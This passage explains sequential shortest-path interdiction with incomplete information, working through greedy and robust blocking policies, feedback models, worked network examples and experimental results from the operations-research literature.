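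Discounting can also make it sensible never to learn the network. In the example with two routes through u, holding the evader at 9 forever has a discounted regret of 1/(1 − β), while opening the short routes once, in round 2, has a discounted regret of 1 + 7β. Opening them gives less regret only if β is above 6/7, or about 0.86. If β is below 6/7, the interdictor should hold the evader at 9 forever, although its undiscounted regret grows without limit.

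A total also does not show how the losses vary. Five journeys with costs of 3, 4, 4, 10 and 10 have the same total as five with costs of 6, 6, 6, 6 and 7. But if a courier has only enough fuel for a journey of cost 8, two journeys fail in the first case and none in the second. Some interdiction models use a threshold for this reason. Ketkov and Prokopyev cite work by Held and co-authors in which the network is uncertain and the interdictor maximizes the probability that the evader's cheapest path costs more than a set amount.

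When the arc costs are detection costs of the form −ln p_a and the journeys are independent, the cumulative loss is −ln of the chance of completing all T journeys unnoticed. A smuggler with a 72 per cent chance of going unnoticed on each of five journeys has about a 19 per cent chance of going unnoticed on all five. Minimizing cumulative loss is therefore the right aim for someone who needs every journey to succeed.

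Minimizing cumulative loss is the wrong aim for a smuggler who wants to complete as many journeys as possible before being caught. If one journey has a 90 per cent chance of success, another has a 50 per cent chance, and capture ends the game, taking the safer journey first gives an expected 0.9 + 0.45 = 1.35 successes. Taking the riskier one first gives 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, although the cumulative loss is the same. If the organization can replace anyone who is caught, the order no longer matters, and the expected number of successes is the sum of the probabilities. Success chances of 90 and 40 per cent then give 1.3 expected successes, while two chances of 60 per cent give 1.2, even though both pairs have the same product and therefore the same cumulative loss.

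Detection is also hard to reconcile with perfect feedback. If the interdictor learns the full route of every journey, it must observe even the smugglers it failed to detect. The model then needs one kind of observation that leads to capture and another that only adds arcs to the interdictor's map.

Regret as defined here also assumes that whatever the evader loses, the interdictor gains. *Learning in Sequential Bilevel Linear Programming* drops this assumption and has the leader maximize its own cumulative benefit against a follower with a separate objective. This changes both how to score policies and which ones are good. Borrero (2017), in *Sequential Bilevel Linear Programming with Incomplete Information and Learning*, found that greedy and robust policies lose their guarantees when the two objectives are not directly opposed, but that policies that plan for the best case instead of the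 worst keep many of those guarantees.

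## How an interdictor learns the network by greedy blocking

An interdictor who knows only part of the network can reach the full-information value in a finite number of rounds without deliberately exploring. In each round, the interdictor blocks k most vital arcs of the observed network. Once the length of the evader's path equals the interdictor's prediction, the interdictor keeps the same arcs blocked. Borrero, Prokopyev and Sauré proposed this rule in *Sequential Shortest Path Interdiction with Incomplete Information* and proved that its regret against a greedy evader is finite. They called such policies "greedy and pessimistic", and later papers call them "greedy and robust".

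### The rule, round by round

In round t, the interdictor does the following:

1. It gives each arc in A_(t−1) its exact cost if it knows that cost, and otherwise the highest cost it considers possible.
2. At these costs, it finds a set I_t of at most k most vital arcs. The length of the shortest known path that remains is its prediction, ẑ_t. If no known path remains, ẑ_t is infinite.
3. It blocks I_t, watches the evader travel along P_t, and adds the arcs of P_t to its map with their exact costs.
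4. If ℓ(P_t) = ẑ_t, it repeats I_t for the rest of the game. Otherwise it goes back to step 1.

Each way of breaking ties in step 2 gives a different policy, and the guarantees below hold for all of them.

A network with a budget of 1 shows the rule at work. It has these arcs:

- s→u at cost 1 and u→f at cost 2
- s→w and w→u, each at cost 3
- u→v and v→f, each at cost 2
- s→f at cost 20
- s→x and x→f, each at cost 10

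The best block is s→u. The evader must then go through w at a cost of 8, so z* is 8. At the start, the interdictor knows only the two high-cost routes, s→f and s→x→f.

| Round | Block | Predicted cost | Evader's path | Loss | Arcs revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s→f | 20 | s→u→f | 3 | s→u, u→f |
| 2 | s→u | 20 | s→w→u→f | 8 | s→w, w→u |
| 3 | u→f | 20 | s→u→v→f | 5 | u→v, v→f |
| 4 | s→u | 8 | s→w→u→f | 8 | none |

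In round 3 the interdictor switches its block from s→u, which was already the best possible choice, to u→f. Both of the short routes it knows end with u→f, so if it blocks that arc, the only known routes left cost 20. If it keeps s→u blocked, the known route through w costs 8. The switch turns out badly because the interdictor has not yet seen the route through v. In round 4 it knows every arc, returns to blocking s→u and predicts the loss correctly.

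The evader's loss can therefore fall from one round to the next, even though the interdictor knows more. The prediction never rises, because new arcs can only add routes to the interdictor's map and an exact cost is never higher than the upper bound it replaces. So no set of blocks can make the shortest known path longer than the best set made it before. The prediction falls to z* from above, while the loss varies below z*.

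### Why a wrong prediction reveals something new

The guarantee rests on two inequalities that hold in every round of the policy:

ℓ(P_t) ≤ z* ≤ ẑ_t

The left-hand one is the earlier point that no k blocks can make a greedy evader pay more than z*.

For the right-hand one, let I* be a set of k most vital arcs of the whole network, and suppose the interdictor blocks the arcs in I* that it knows, which may not be all of them. Every path this leaves open on its map also avoids the rest of I*, since those arcs are not on the map. The real cost of such a path is therefore at least z*, and the interdictor's assumed costs are never lower than the real ones. This choice of blocks therefore gives a prediction of at least z*, and so ẑ_t, the highest prediction over all choices, is also at least z*.

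Suppose the evader's cost is lower than the interdictor predicted. If the interdictor had known every arc of P_t and its exact cost, P_t would have been an open path on its map, and the prediction could not have exceeded ℓ(P_t). The evader must therefore have used at least one arc that the interdictor had not seen or knew only within bounds. Under perfect feedback, the interdictor learns that arc's exact cost.

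This can happen only once per arc. If the interdictor starts without knowing the exact costs of m arcs, including arcs it has never seen, it makes at most m wrong predictions and is right by round m + 1. Borrero states the simpler bound that time-stability is at most the number of arcs in the network. In the example, m is 6, but the interdictor makes only three wrong predictions because each path reveals two arcs.

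Learning problems usually force a choice between exploiting what one knows and exploring to learn more. The standard model is the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler must decide how often to try slot machines with uncertain payouts. Borrero and colleagues point out that if every set of blocks were treated as a separate machine, the usual regret bounds would grow exponentially with the size of the problem. With the greedy rule, an interdictor in a network of 100 arcs makes at most 100 wrong predictions, however many arcs it can block. This is because paths share arcs, and what the interdictor learns about one arc applies to every set of blocks.

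The greedy interdictor learns about the network without deliberately exploring it. It chooses the blocks that look best given its current beliefs, and if those beliefs are wrong in a way that helps the evader, the evader exploits the error and so reveals it.

### When a correct prediction proves that the blocks are optimal

If the evader's path P_t has length exactly ẑ_t, the two inequalities imply that ℓ(P_t) = z* = ẑ_t. The interdictor then knows immediately that its blocks have forced the full-information value. Borrero and colleagues call this a certificate of optimality in real time.

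The interdictor can get the certificate without a complete map of the network. Suppose node w and its two arcs were removed from the example. After round 1, the interdictor knows s→u→f and the two routes of cost 20. If it blocks s→u, it predicts that the evader's route will have cost 20, and it does, so the interdictor has found the best block without seeing the arcs through v.

This variant also shows why the interdictor should then stop moving its blocks. The certificate covers only the blocks that the evader has just tested, not others that look equally good. On the interdictor's map, blocking u→f is as good as blocking s→u, since either one leaves only the routes of cost 20. But if the interdictor switched to u→f in the next round, the evader would take a route through v that costs 5.

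An interdictor can also force the evader onto a path of length z* before it can prove that z* is optimal. In the five-node network with k = 2 and no initial information, the evader first takes a path of length 10 in round 4. The interdictor had blocked every path it knew, so it predicted an infinite length and could not rule out better blocks. It has the proof only in round 5, when it knows every arc and its prediction of 10 matches the length of the evader's path.

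Even a wrong prediction puts an upper limit on the interdictor's regret. Since z* lies between ℓ(P_t) and ẑ_t, the regret in round t is at most ẑ_t − ℓ(P_t). In round 3 of the example, the interdictor predicts 20 and sees a loss of 5, so its regret in that round is at most 15 (the actual regret is 3).

Past losses narrow the range further, because z* is at least the highest loss so far. After the evader's loss of 8 in round 2, the interdictor knows that z* is at least 8. When its prediction drops to 8 in round 4, the interdictor knows before the evader sets out that z* is exactly 8 and that the block from round 2 achieves it.

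The certificate is valid only if the blocks were most vital in the observed network. An interdictor who never blocks anything in the five-node network predicts a loss of 3 from round 2 onwards and is right every time, although it could force a loss of 10. With arbitrary blocks, the prediction is the length of the shortest known path they leave open, which can be well below z*.

The mistake is harder to spot in the earlier network with two short routes through node u, where an interdictor who keeps blocking s→p and s→q holds the evader at 9 instead of 10. Once the interdictor has seen s→r→f, it correctly predicts 9 in every round. But s→r→f is the only complete path on its map, so the most vital arcs are on that path. A greedy interdictor would move a block there and so discover u→f, the arc it needs to block.

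This condition requires the interdictor to solve an NP-hard problem exactly in each round. If the network is too large for that, the interdictor can get a weaker guarantee from an integer-programming solver that stops early. The solver still gives an upper bound on ẑ_t, which is also an upper bound on z*. Subtracting the evader's loss from this bound gives the interdictor's maximum possible regret in that round. For example, if the bound is 105 and the evader's loss is 100, the regret is at most 5.

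The proof also requires that the evader be greedy and that the evader and interdictor have opposed aims. If their aims were not opposed, discovering a new route could raise the best result the interdictor can hope for.

### Arcs whose costs are known only within bounds

The interdictor may know that an arc exists without knowing its exact cost. A map may show a mountain track, for instance, but not how long it takes to cross in winter. If the interdictor has only a lower and an upper bound on the cost, the greedy and pessimistic policies assume the upper bound. Ketkov and Prokopyev explain that this assumption is pessimistic from the evader's point of view, because a high cost is the evader's worst case. It is optimistic for the interdictor.

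The interdictor may stop learning if it doesn't make the worst-case assumption, for instance if it assumes the lower bound to be cautious or the midpoint to be right on average. Borrero, Prokopyev and Sauré give an example in which this happens.

A network with two routes shows the problem. The direct arc s→f costs 16, but the interdictor knows only that it costs between 4 and 18. The other route, s→u→f, has a known cost of 12. The interdictor can block one arc. It should block s→u, which leaves the evader only the direct arc, at a cost of 16. If it assumes the lower bound or the midpoint for the direct arc, it blocks s→f instead and has a regret of 4 in every round.

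| Assumed cost of s→f | Block | Predicted cost | Evader pays | Interdictor learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (lower bound) | s→f | 12 | 12 | nothing |
| 11 (midpoint) | s→f | 12 | 12 | nothing |
| 18 (upper bound) | s→u | 18 | 16 | s→f costs 16 |

If the interdictor believes that the direct arc s→f is the lower-cost route, it blocks that arc. The evader then cannot use s→f, so the interdictor does not learn its true cost. The interdictor predicts the loss correctly, but this does not show that it blocked the best arc. It underestimates the cost of s→f, which is not the most vital arc at the true costs of the two routes.

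Greedy blocking corrects overestimates of arc costs but may not correct underestimates. An interdictor who overestimates an arc's cost tends to leave it open, and if the arc helps the evader, the evader takes it and reveals its true cost. An interdictor who underestimates the cost tends to block the arc, and may keep blocking it for the rest of the game without learning the true cost. Borrero and colleagues therefore stress that greedy blocking leads to discovery only when combined with worst-case estimates.

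The upper bound can still be the worse guess on a particular network. Suppose the true cost of s→f is 5, so the interdictor should block it and force a loss of 12. An interdictor that guesses the midpoint does this from the start and has no regret. If it guesses the upper bound instead, it blocks s→u in round 1, observes a loss of only 5, and switches to blocking s→f in round 2, for a total regret of 7.

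However, the interdictor who guesses the midpoint predicts that the evader's path will have length 12, and observes a length of 12, whether the arc's length is 5 or 16. It therefore cannot tell whether it is doing as well as possible or losing 4 in every round.

If every cost from 4 to 18 is equally likely, the upper-bound rule has an expected regret of about 2.3 in round 1 and none afterwards, while the midpoint rule has an expected regret of about 1.3 in every round. The midpoint rule therefore has the lower total expected regret only if the game lasts one round.

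### How slow the learning can be

Finite regret can still be very large. For example, a road from s to f might consist of ten arcs in a row, each of cost 1. Each arc has its own detour of two further arcs. Nine of the detours cost 2 each, and the tenth costs 100. The interdictor has one block and no initial information. It should block the arc with the expensive detour, which makes the whole journey cost 109.

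In round 1 the evader reveals the ten arcs of the road. Blocking any one of them would close the only route the interdictor knows, so it picks one. If that arc has a short detour, the evader takes a route of length 11 and reveals the detour. The interdictor now knows two routes, which share the nine remaining arcs of the road. Blocking any of those nine would close both known routes, so the interdictor moves its block to one of them, and the same thing happens again.

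The greedy rule makes the interdictor try all ten arcs, whatever their order. Even if it finds the high-cost detour early, it moves on to other arcs, because it prefers a block that leaves no known path to one that leaves a known path of cost 109. Its total regret is 981, made up of 99 in round 1 and 98 in each of the nine rounds in which it blocks an arc with a low-cost detour. The semi-oracle, which knows the network but can block only revealed arcs, blocks the right arc from round 2 on and has a total regret of 99.

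If the road has n arcs, the network has 3n arcs and the greedy interdictor reaches stability after n or n + 1 rounds, so the time it needs grows in proportion to the size of the network. The regret can also grow without limit. For example, it rises from 981 to 9,981 if the long detour has length 1,000 instead of 100.

A valley road with many small bypasses and one bad mountain pass would have roughly this shape. An interdictor that kept the same blocking choice after first seeing a loss of 109 would do better here than the greedy one. But it could not know that none of the untried arcs had a detour of 1,000, and if one did, it would lose far more by not switching.

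On other networks, no policy can learn quickly. Suppose that ten parallel arcs run from s to f, and that the interdictor can block nine of them but knows only that each costs between 4 and 18. Each round reveals the cost of at most one new arc, because the evader uses only one. For any deterministic interdictor, there is a network on which the first nine arcs it learns about cost 5 and the last costs 16, so it spends at least nine rounds with a regret of 11 each. The greedy interdictor spends exactly nine such rounds.

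Borrero and colleagues proved that, for interdiction problems in general, no policy has better worst-case time-stability across problems of the same size than the greedy and robust ones. The result concerns only the hardest problem of each size, so another policy could still learn faster on most road networks.

Borrero, Prokopyev and Sauré also proved that the greedy and pessimistic policies form an efficient class. One case partly explains why no policy outside the class dominates it. Suppose k blocks cannot cut the known network. As far as the interdictor can tell, its map may be complete and every uncertain arc may cost its upper bound. If so, a greedy interdictor has no regret from round 1, while one whose blocks are not most vital on the map incurs regret immediately.

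The argument also covers an interdictor who follows the greedy rule at first and departs from it later. Until the departure, the interdictor's choices and the paths it observes match those under some greedy policy. If the map is complete at that moment, departing incurs a loss that continuing to block greedily would avoid. This is one reason the theory requires the evader to break its own ties consistently. Otherwise the evader might choose different paths on two networks that should look the same to the interdictor.

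### How the policies did in experiments

Borrero, Prokopyev and Sauré tested the policies on shortest-path problems in which the interdictor had perfect feedback but initially knew only bounds on the arc costs. According to Ketkov and Prokopyev, the results confirmed that the greedy and robust policies performed better than several other benchmark policies.

Borrero and colleagues say that the amount of initial information can matter a great deal in shortest-path interdiction. In their later tests, which involved an attacker and a defender with 15 assets, it made little difference to the greedy and robust policies.

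In one setting of those later tests, the attacker knew all 15 assets but knew each one's profit only within bounds. Over 30 instances, the greedy and robust policy had an average time-stability of 2.6 periods, compared with 6.8 for a rule that assumes each profit is at the midpoint of its bounds. A rule that made new random guesses every period averaged 18.1, close to the score of 21 that Borrero and colleagues gave to a run that did not stabilize within the 20 periods.

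Random guessing does badly on this measure partly because the attacker keeps guessing, so it may find the best attack and then abandon it. Borrero and colleagues also tried a version in which the attacker stops guessing once a prediction comes true. That version averaged 16.3, only slightly better. Without worst-case estimates, a correct prediction does not prove that the attack is the best one, so the attacker can stop too soon and repeat a poor attack until the end.

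In the same setting, the greedy and robust policy needed far fewer periods than its theoretical maximum of 15. The semi-oracle's time-stability was zero because an attacker who knows every asset and the profits at the start can use the best attack immediately. When the attacker initially knew only five assets, the semi-oracle needed 1.5 periods on average and the greedy and robust policy needed 2.5, so not knowing the other assets and the exact profits delayed the attacker by only about one period.

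## What changes when the interdictor sees less

Under perfect feedback, a greedy interdictor learns the exact cost of at least one new arc from each wrong prediction, so it makes no more wrong predictions than there are arcs. With weaker feedback, it can still recognize the best blocks when it finds them, because that requires only the total cost of the evader's journey, but finding them may take much longer. The same limit on wrong predictions holds if the interdictor sees the evader's route and the total cost, but if it sees only the total, it may have to try almost every possible set of blocks.

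### What one journey reveals

Suppose a road from s to f runs through u, and the interdictor knows only that each of its two arcs costs between 1 and 5. The true costs are 2 and 4, so an evader who takes this road pays 6. The interdictor's conclusions depend on what it sees:

| What the interdictor sees | What it can conclude |
|---|---|
| The route and the cost of each arc | s→u costs 2 and u→f costs 4 |
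| The route and the total | the two costs add up to 6 |
| The total | some open path costs 6, and no open path costs less |

An interdictor who sees the route and its total cost has one equation with two unknowns. A later journey may supply a second equation. If the evader goes from s to u and then takes a detour that the interdictor knows costs 7, a total of 9 means that s→u costs 2 and, from the first equation, that u→f costs 4.

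Until then, either arc might cost 5, but they can't both cost 5. Including only one of them might add 5 to a path's cost, while including both adds 6, not 10. The interdictor can therefore no longer assign each arc its worst-case cost and look for the shortest path. It has to work out the highest possible cost of each path separately.

Borrero and colleagues define feedback for a wider class of games, in which the evader carries out activities at various levels, such as running a power station at half capacity. They distinguish three kinds:

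- Standard feedback consists of the total cost and a list of the activities in use.
- Value-perfect feedback adds the unit cost of each activity in use.
- Response-perfect feedback adds the level of each activity in use, but not its unit cost.

On a path, the evader uses each arc fully or not at all, so knowing which arcs it used is enough to know their levels. Standard and response-perfect feedback are therefore equivalent in shortest-path games and share the middle row of the table. Value-perfect feedback is in the top row. *Sequential Shortest Path Interdiction with Incomplete Information and Limited Feedback* is in the bottom row because its interdictor learns less than standard feedback provides.

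### A general model

In the wider class of games, a leader allocates resources x within the limits Hx ≤ h. A follower then chooses the levels y of its activities by solving this problem:

minimize c·y, subject to: Fy + Lx ≤ r and y ≥ 0

The leader tries to maximize the follower's minimum cost. In shortest-path interdiction, Hx ≤ h limits the leader to k blocks. The follower's constraints make y a path from s to f and require y_a + x_a ≤ 1, so the evader cannot use a blocked arc. The same formulation covers an attacker who disables some of a defender's assets while the defender runs the rest for profit.

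The leader starts with a set U_0 of cost lists that it considers possible and narrows it as the game goes on. Any linear inequalities can describe this set. Separate bounds on each cost are the simplest case, but the leader might also know, for example, that two river crossings together take at most an hour. A greedy and robust leader chooses x to achieve

ẑ_t = max over x of min over y of max over ĉ in U_t of ĉ·y

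In the formula, read from right to left, the leader gives each response y its highest possible cost, assumes the follower picks the response with the lowest such cost, and chooses the resources that maximize the result. The innermost problem is a linear program, so the leader can replace it with its dual, a minimization that merges with the follower's problem. Replacing the merged problem with its optimality conditions gives a mixed-integer program that commercial solvers can handle.

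The inequalities ℓ(P_t) ≤ z* ≤ ẑ_t carry over to this model, with the follower's total cost in place of the path's. A leader who sees the total can always compare it with ẑ_t, so a correct prediction proves that the leader's choice is optimal under all three kinds of feedback. They differ in what a wrong prediction teaches:

| Feedback | What a wrong prediction reveals | Most rounds before stability |
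|---|---|---|
| Standard | possibly nothing | no general bound |
| Value-perfect | the exact cost of at least one activity | number of activities without an exactly known cost at the start |
| Response-perfect | a new activity, or a new equation for the costs | dimension of U_0 plus the number of initially unknown activities |

The dimension of U_0 is the number of independent ways the costs can still vary. Two arcs with separate bounds give a dimension of 2, and learning their sum reduces it to 1. Under response-perfect feedback, a wrong prediction with no new activities always gives the leader an equation independent of those it already has, so the dimension falls by at least 1. If the follower reveals three new activities at once, their unknown costs can raise the dimension by 3, but learning the total cost for that round lowers it by 1. When the dimension reaches 0, the leader knows every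 cost on its list.

The greedy and robust policies remain weakly optimal, Borrero and colleagues' term for the earlier result that no policy has a better worst case, under both value-perfect and response-perfect feedback. Seeing the separate arc costs therefore does not improve the worst case. In the earlier example with ten parallel arcs and nine blocks, each journey uses a single arc, so the total cost is that arc's cost.

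The leader may also be unsure of the follower's constraints, for instance how much fuel each activity uses. The bound for value-perfect feedback still holds if the leader also learns these quantities for each activity in use. Response-perfect feedback is weaker here because seeing that the follower stayed within its fuel limit gives the leader only an inequality, which may shrink the set of possibilities without reducing its dimension. Borrero and colleagues proved a bound only for cases where all the constraints are equalities or the leader can see how much of some relevant limit is unused, and they left the general case open.

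### Tests with 15 assets

The earlier experiments with an attacker and 15 assets also measured how much the attacker gains from seeing separate values. The defender ran its assets within two budgets. The attacker had bounds on each unknown quantity in some tests and only a joint limit on a weighted sum of them in others. The benchmark attacker assumed values near the centre of the possible range. The table gives the average time-stability over 30 instances when the attacker knew all 15 assets from the start.

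| What the attacker was unsure of | Greedy and robust, value-perfect | Greedy and robust, response-perfect | Central estimates, value-perfect | Central estimates, response-perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profits, separate bounds | 2.6 | 3.2 | 6.8 | 8.8 |
| Profits, joint limit | 1.8 | 6.4 | 2.5 | 8.1 |
| Profits and budget use, separate bounds | 3.1 | 4.7 | 11.5 | 16.2 |
| Profits and budget use, joint limits | 1.8 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 16.2 |

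Weaker feedback slowed the greedy and robust attacker only a little when it had separate bounds, but by a factor of about four when it had joint limits. When the defender runs several assets at once, the attacker learns each asset's profit from value-perfect feedback, but only a single equation from a total. Even so, when only profits were uncertain, the greedy and robust attacker took at most 6.4 periods on average, well below the theoretical bound of 15. It also did well in the response-perfect tests with uncertain budget use, where no bound is known.

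### When the interdictor sees only the total

From a total of z, the interdictor learns two things about the paths it left open: none costs less than z, and at least one costs exactly z. The first fact is a list of ordinary inequalities, but these only raise the lower bounds on the costs, and a greedy interdictor bases its predictions on the upper bounds. The second could bring the upper bounds down, but it doesn't identify which path costs z. For example, if two paths are open, each might cost up to 18, and the total is 5, then either path could still cost 18, but not both.

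Seeing only the total cost of the evader's route also makes it harder to keep track of which costs are possible. The set of possible costs, which remains a single polyhedron when the interdictor sees the route itself, becomes a union of regions, one for each path the evader might have taken. Each new total can split these regions further.

*Limited Feedback* reports that a class of greedy policies can need exponentially many rounds in this setting. Yang, Borrero and colleagues, in *SPI with Incomplete Information and Limited Feedback*, the paper's online supplement, trace a small case with a budget of 2. Its numbers correspond to a network with three separate two-arc routes from node 1 to node 5. The routes through nodes 2, 3 and 4 cost 2, 3 and 4, but the interdictor's upper bounds put them at 7, 6 and 5, which is the reverse order. The best blocks close the routes through 2 and 3. After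 an opening round without blocks, play runs as follows:

| Rounds | Routes left open | Predicted cost | Evader pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | through 2 | 7 | 2 |
| 5–8 | through 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 9 | through 2 or 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 10–13 | through 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 14 | through 3 or 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 15 | through 2 or 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 16 | through 4 | 4 | 4 |

The network has six arcs and therefore 15 pairs, and the interdictor tries every pair before it settles on one. Four different pairs close the same two routes, because the interdictor can block either arc of each route. In this trace, the interdictor learns from each total only the value of blocking that pair, so it tries all four. With 11 such routes and a budget of 10, there are 1,024 ways to leave only a given route open. If the upper bounds are again in reverse order, the interdictor spends at least 10,240 rounds before it first leaves only the most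 expensive route open.

Better reasoning would save the interdictor rounds on this network. When only the route through node 2 is open, a total of 2 must come from that route, so the interdictor could skip the other three pairs that leave it open. It would then reach the best blocks in round 3 and prove they are the best in round 4.

On other networks, an interdictor that sees only the evader's total cost can do no better than try one set of arcs after another. Suppose 20 parallel arcs run from s to f, ten of cost 1 and ten of cost 10, and the interdictor can block ten. It knows that each arc costs between 1 and 10. Unless it blocks exactly the ten low-cost arcs, at least one of them stays open and the evader's total cost is 1. Seeing that total rules out only the set just tried, even if the interdictor knows that there are exactly ten low-cost arcs. There are 184,756 sets of ten, so if every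 arrangement is equally likely, even the best policy takes about 92,000 rounds on average to find the right one. An interdictor that could see which arc the evader used would learn of one low-cost arc after each wrong prediction, so it would make at most ten wrong predictions.

### The comparison with bandit methods

The network with 20 parallel arcs behaves like a row of slot machines, only one of which pays out. In the adversarial bandit problem, the payouts need not follow any fixed pattern. A standard algorithm for this problem keeps a score for each machine and learns about a machine only by playing it. With N machines and T rounds, its regret bound is of order √(N·T), ignoring logarithms. This improves on the obvious bound, proportional to T, only when T is larger than N. If each way of placing five blocks among 100 arcs is treated as a machine, N is more than 75 million, so an improvement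 requires more than 75 million rounds.

According to Borrero and colleagues, the bounds are exponential because bandit algorithms make no specific assumptions about how actions relate to costs, and so cannot use what one set of blocks reveals about another.

Some online learning methods use structure, for example by assuming that the cost is a linear or convex function of the decision. This assumption fails here because of the evader's reply. In the five-node network, blocking either 1→2 or 3→4 alone raises the evader's cost by 1, but blocking both raises it by 7.

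Value-perfect feedback is close to what the bandit literature calls semi-bandit feedback, in which a gambler plays a combination of machines and sees the payout of each one. The interdictor learns less than the gambler because it sees the costs of the arcs the evader chose but learns nothing about the arcs it blocked itself. *Playing Repeated Network Interdiction Games with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Guo, An and Tran-Thanh, 2017) uses adversarial online learning to build a strategy with performance guarantees for a defender who starts with no knowledge of the adversary or the environment. Such methods suit an evader who may not be greedy, but their regret bounds usually keep growing with the number of rounds, whereas a greedy and robust interdictor facing a greedy evader eventually stops incurring regret.

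Another way to avoid treating each action separately is to assume that similar actions provoke similar responses. Sessa (2020) and three co-authors do this for a learner who moves first against unknown opponents, using kernels, functions that measure similarity. Whether the assumption fits interdiction depends on the network. It would not help with the 20 parallel arcs, where getting nine of the ten blocks right achieves no more than getting none right.

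### Occasional sightings of the route

*Limited Feedback* considers several kinds of randomized feedback, in which the interdictor sometimes learns more than the total. It proves that the expected number of rounds is then polynomial, so the interdictor does not need to see every journey.

If the interdictor sees the whole route with probability p in each round, independently of everything else, and otherwise sees only the total cost, then in rounds without a sighting it only needs to check whether the total matches its prediction. When its prediction is wrong and it also sees the route, it gains a new independent equation, as under response-perfect feedback. If it starts with m arcs of uncertain cost, it can gain at most m such equations, and it waits an average of 1/p wrong predictions for each. The expected number of wrong predictions is therefore at most m/p, which is 1,000 for m = 100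 and p = 0.1. With the same p, it would take about 100 rounds to find the ten low-cost arcs among the 20 parallel arcs, compared with 92,000 if it saw only totals.

An informer who reports one shipment in ten may therefore be far more useful than an exact record of what every shipment cost. The argument requires that sightings be independent of the route. If the interdictor never gets reports from one valley, its predictions there may stay wrong indefinitely.

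Yang and colleagues tested two kinds of partial feedback, one with occasional information about the route and the other with occasional information about both the route and arc costs. One set of networks had a source, three layers of seven nodes, a sink and an average of about 88 arcs. The interdictor could place its six blocks in more than 500 million ways. The table gives the average time-stability over 20 networks of each type, with both probabilities set to one half. A run that had not stabilized after 500 rounds counts as 500.

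| Distribution of costs | Greedy, total only | Greedy, some routes | Greedy, some routes and costs | Midpoint estimates, some routes and costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-skewed | 341.6 | 12.7 | 7.3 | 325.7 |
| Symmetric | 500 | 31.3 | 19.2 | 128.5 |
| Left-skewed | 500 | 43.8 | 24.7 | 27.0 |

The greedy interdictor failed on all 20 networks with symmetric costs and all 20 with left-skewed costs when it saw only totals. Seeing some of the routes was enough for it to succeed on every network in the table. The average of 325.7 for midpoint estimates combines very different results, since the interdictor never stabilized on 13 of the 20 networks and stabilized almost immediately on the other seven.

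Worst-case estimates are less attractive when the interdictor sees only totals and does not use them to update the costs. In tests on the same type of network with two blocks, the greedy interdictor took an average of 82 rounds with right-skewed costs, compared with 201 when using midpoint estimates. With symmetric costs, it took 382 rounds, compared with 133 when using midpoint estimates. High estimates make almost every untried set of blocks look promising, and without sightings the interdictor has to rule these sets out one by one. With midpoint estimates it has fewer sets to try, but it has no proof when it stops.

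Changes in the probability of a sighting mattered most when that probability was low. On networks with ten layers and the least favourable of three sets of initial bounds, the greedy interdictor with some route information never stabilized within 200 rounds when the probability was zero. It took an average of 155 rounds to stabilize at a probability of 0.2, 30 at 0.5 and 7 at 1. With the most favourable bounds, the average fell from 150 rounds to 3 over the same range, so good initial estimates can partly make up for poor observation.

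Yang and colleagues also relaxed the assumption that the evader always takes the shortest path. In one test, the evader took the second-shortest path a tenth of the time, and the interdictor occasionally received information about routes and costs. On random networks of 50 nodes with right-skewed costs, the greedy interdictor stabilized after 29 rounds on average, and the interdictor using midpoint estimates after 78. On networks of 15 nodes with symmetric costs, the greedy interdictor again stabilized sooner, after 14 rounds compared with 24, but its total regret was higher, at 107 compared with 63. Trying blocks that look good only under extreme estimates adds regret, and over 100 rounds the faster convergence did not make up for it.

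### When the evader's aims are unknown

So far the interdictor has been unsure of the costs but certain that the evader minimizes the same quantity that it wants to maximize. Without that certainty, even a full view of the route may not be enough. Suppose the police can close one of three routes, and they care about the chance of making a seizure, while the smuggler cares about travel time:

- Route 1 takes the smuggler 1 hour and is worth 5 to the police.
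- Route 2 takes 3 hours and is worth 10, but the police know only that it takes between 2 and 8 hours.
- Route 3 takes 4 hours and is worth nothing.

The police should close route 1, which sends the smuggler to route 2. If they wrongly assume that route 2 takes 8 hours, they expect the smuggler to turn to route 3 instead, so they leave route 1 open and the smuggler's trip takes 5 hours. Because they predicted this time, they don't notice the mistake and repeat it forever.

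*Learning in Sequential Bilevel Linear Programming* replaces the worst case for the follower with the best case for the leader. The police then assume route 2 is quick enough to attract the smuggler, so they close route 1 and get the 10 they hoped for. If route 2 had taken 6 hours, they would have got nothing once, learned that the smuggler prefers route 3, and gone back to leaving route 1 open. These greedy and best-case policies also provide a proof of optimality when a prediction comes true, and the leader can compute them by solving a series of mixed-integer programs. When the two sides have opposite aims, the follower's worst case is the leader's best case, so the earlier theory needed no distinction between them.

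*Essays on Interdiction Problems in Novel Settings* (Yang, 2022) considers an interdictor who sees every route in full but does not know how the evader ranks them. If the evader takes 1→3→4 while 1→2→4 is also open, the interdictor learns that the evader prefers 1→3→4, but not by how much or why. The interdictor has to infer the ranking from such comparisons. Yang designs policies that reach the blocks it would choose with full information in as few rounds as possible.

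An interdictor who sees the evader's choices but not the costs cannot fully determine those costs. Doubling every cost, for instance, leaves the evader's preferred path unchanged. *Learning the Follower's Objective Function in Sequential Bilevel Games* (2023) compares two learning methods. The multiplicative-weights method, which adjusts its estimates by a factor after each round, guarantees convergence only for the values of the follower's objective. The other method finds an objective that would explain the observed response, using the conditions that any optimal response must satisfy. It can learn the objective function itself, but it needs more and stronger assumptions.

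An interdictor does not need this learning if it already knows the network and how the traveller chooses, as in the earlier game by Aman and colleagues, where the traveller is short-sighted. One of their applications is a defender laying mines against attackers who can examine only the arcs directly ahead.

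## An evader who plans several rounds ahead

A greedy evader takes the shortest open path even if this reveals the arcs that the interdictor most needs to block. A strategic evader can sometimes travel a shorter total distance by taking a slightly longer path first and keeping those arcs hidden. Ketkov and Prokopyev showed that finding the best plan is hard even for two rounds, but that a simple rule that looks two rounds ahead beats greedy evasion more often than it loses to it. The total reduction in distance against a greedy interdictor is limited, however far ahead the evader plans.

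### The evader's problem

The evader chooses the paths P_1 to P_T to solve this problem:

minimise ℓ(P_1) + … + ℓ(P_T), subject to these conditions in every round t:

1. P_t runs from s to f and avoids I_t.
2. I_t maximises z(G[A_(t−1) \ I]) over all sets I of at most k arcs in A_(t−1).
3. A_t = A_(t−1) ∪ P_t.

The evader can predict the interdictor's blocks, so they appear as a constraint in the evader's planning problem. Unless stated otherwise, the interdictor in this section is a greedy semi-oracle, which breaks ties to maximize the evader's cost in the current round.

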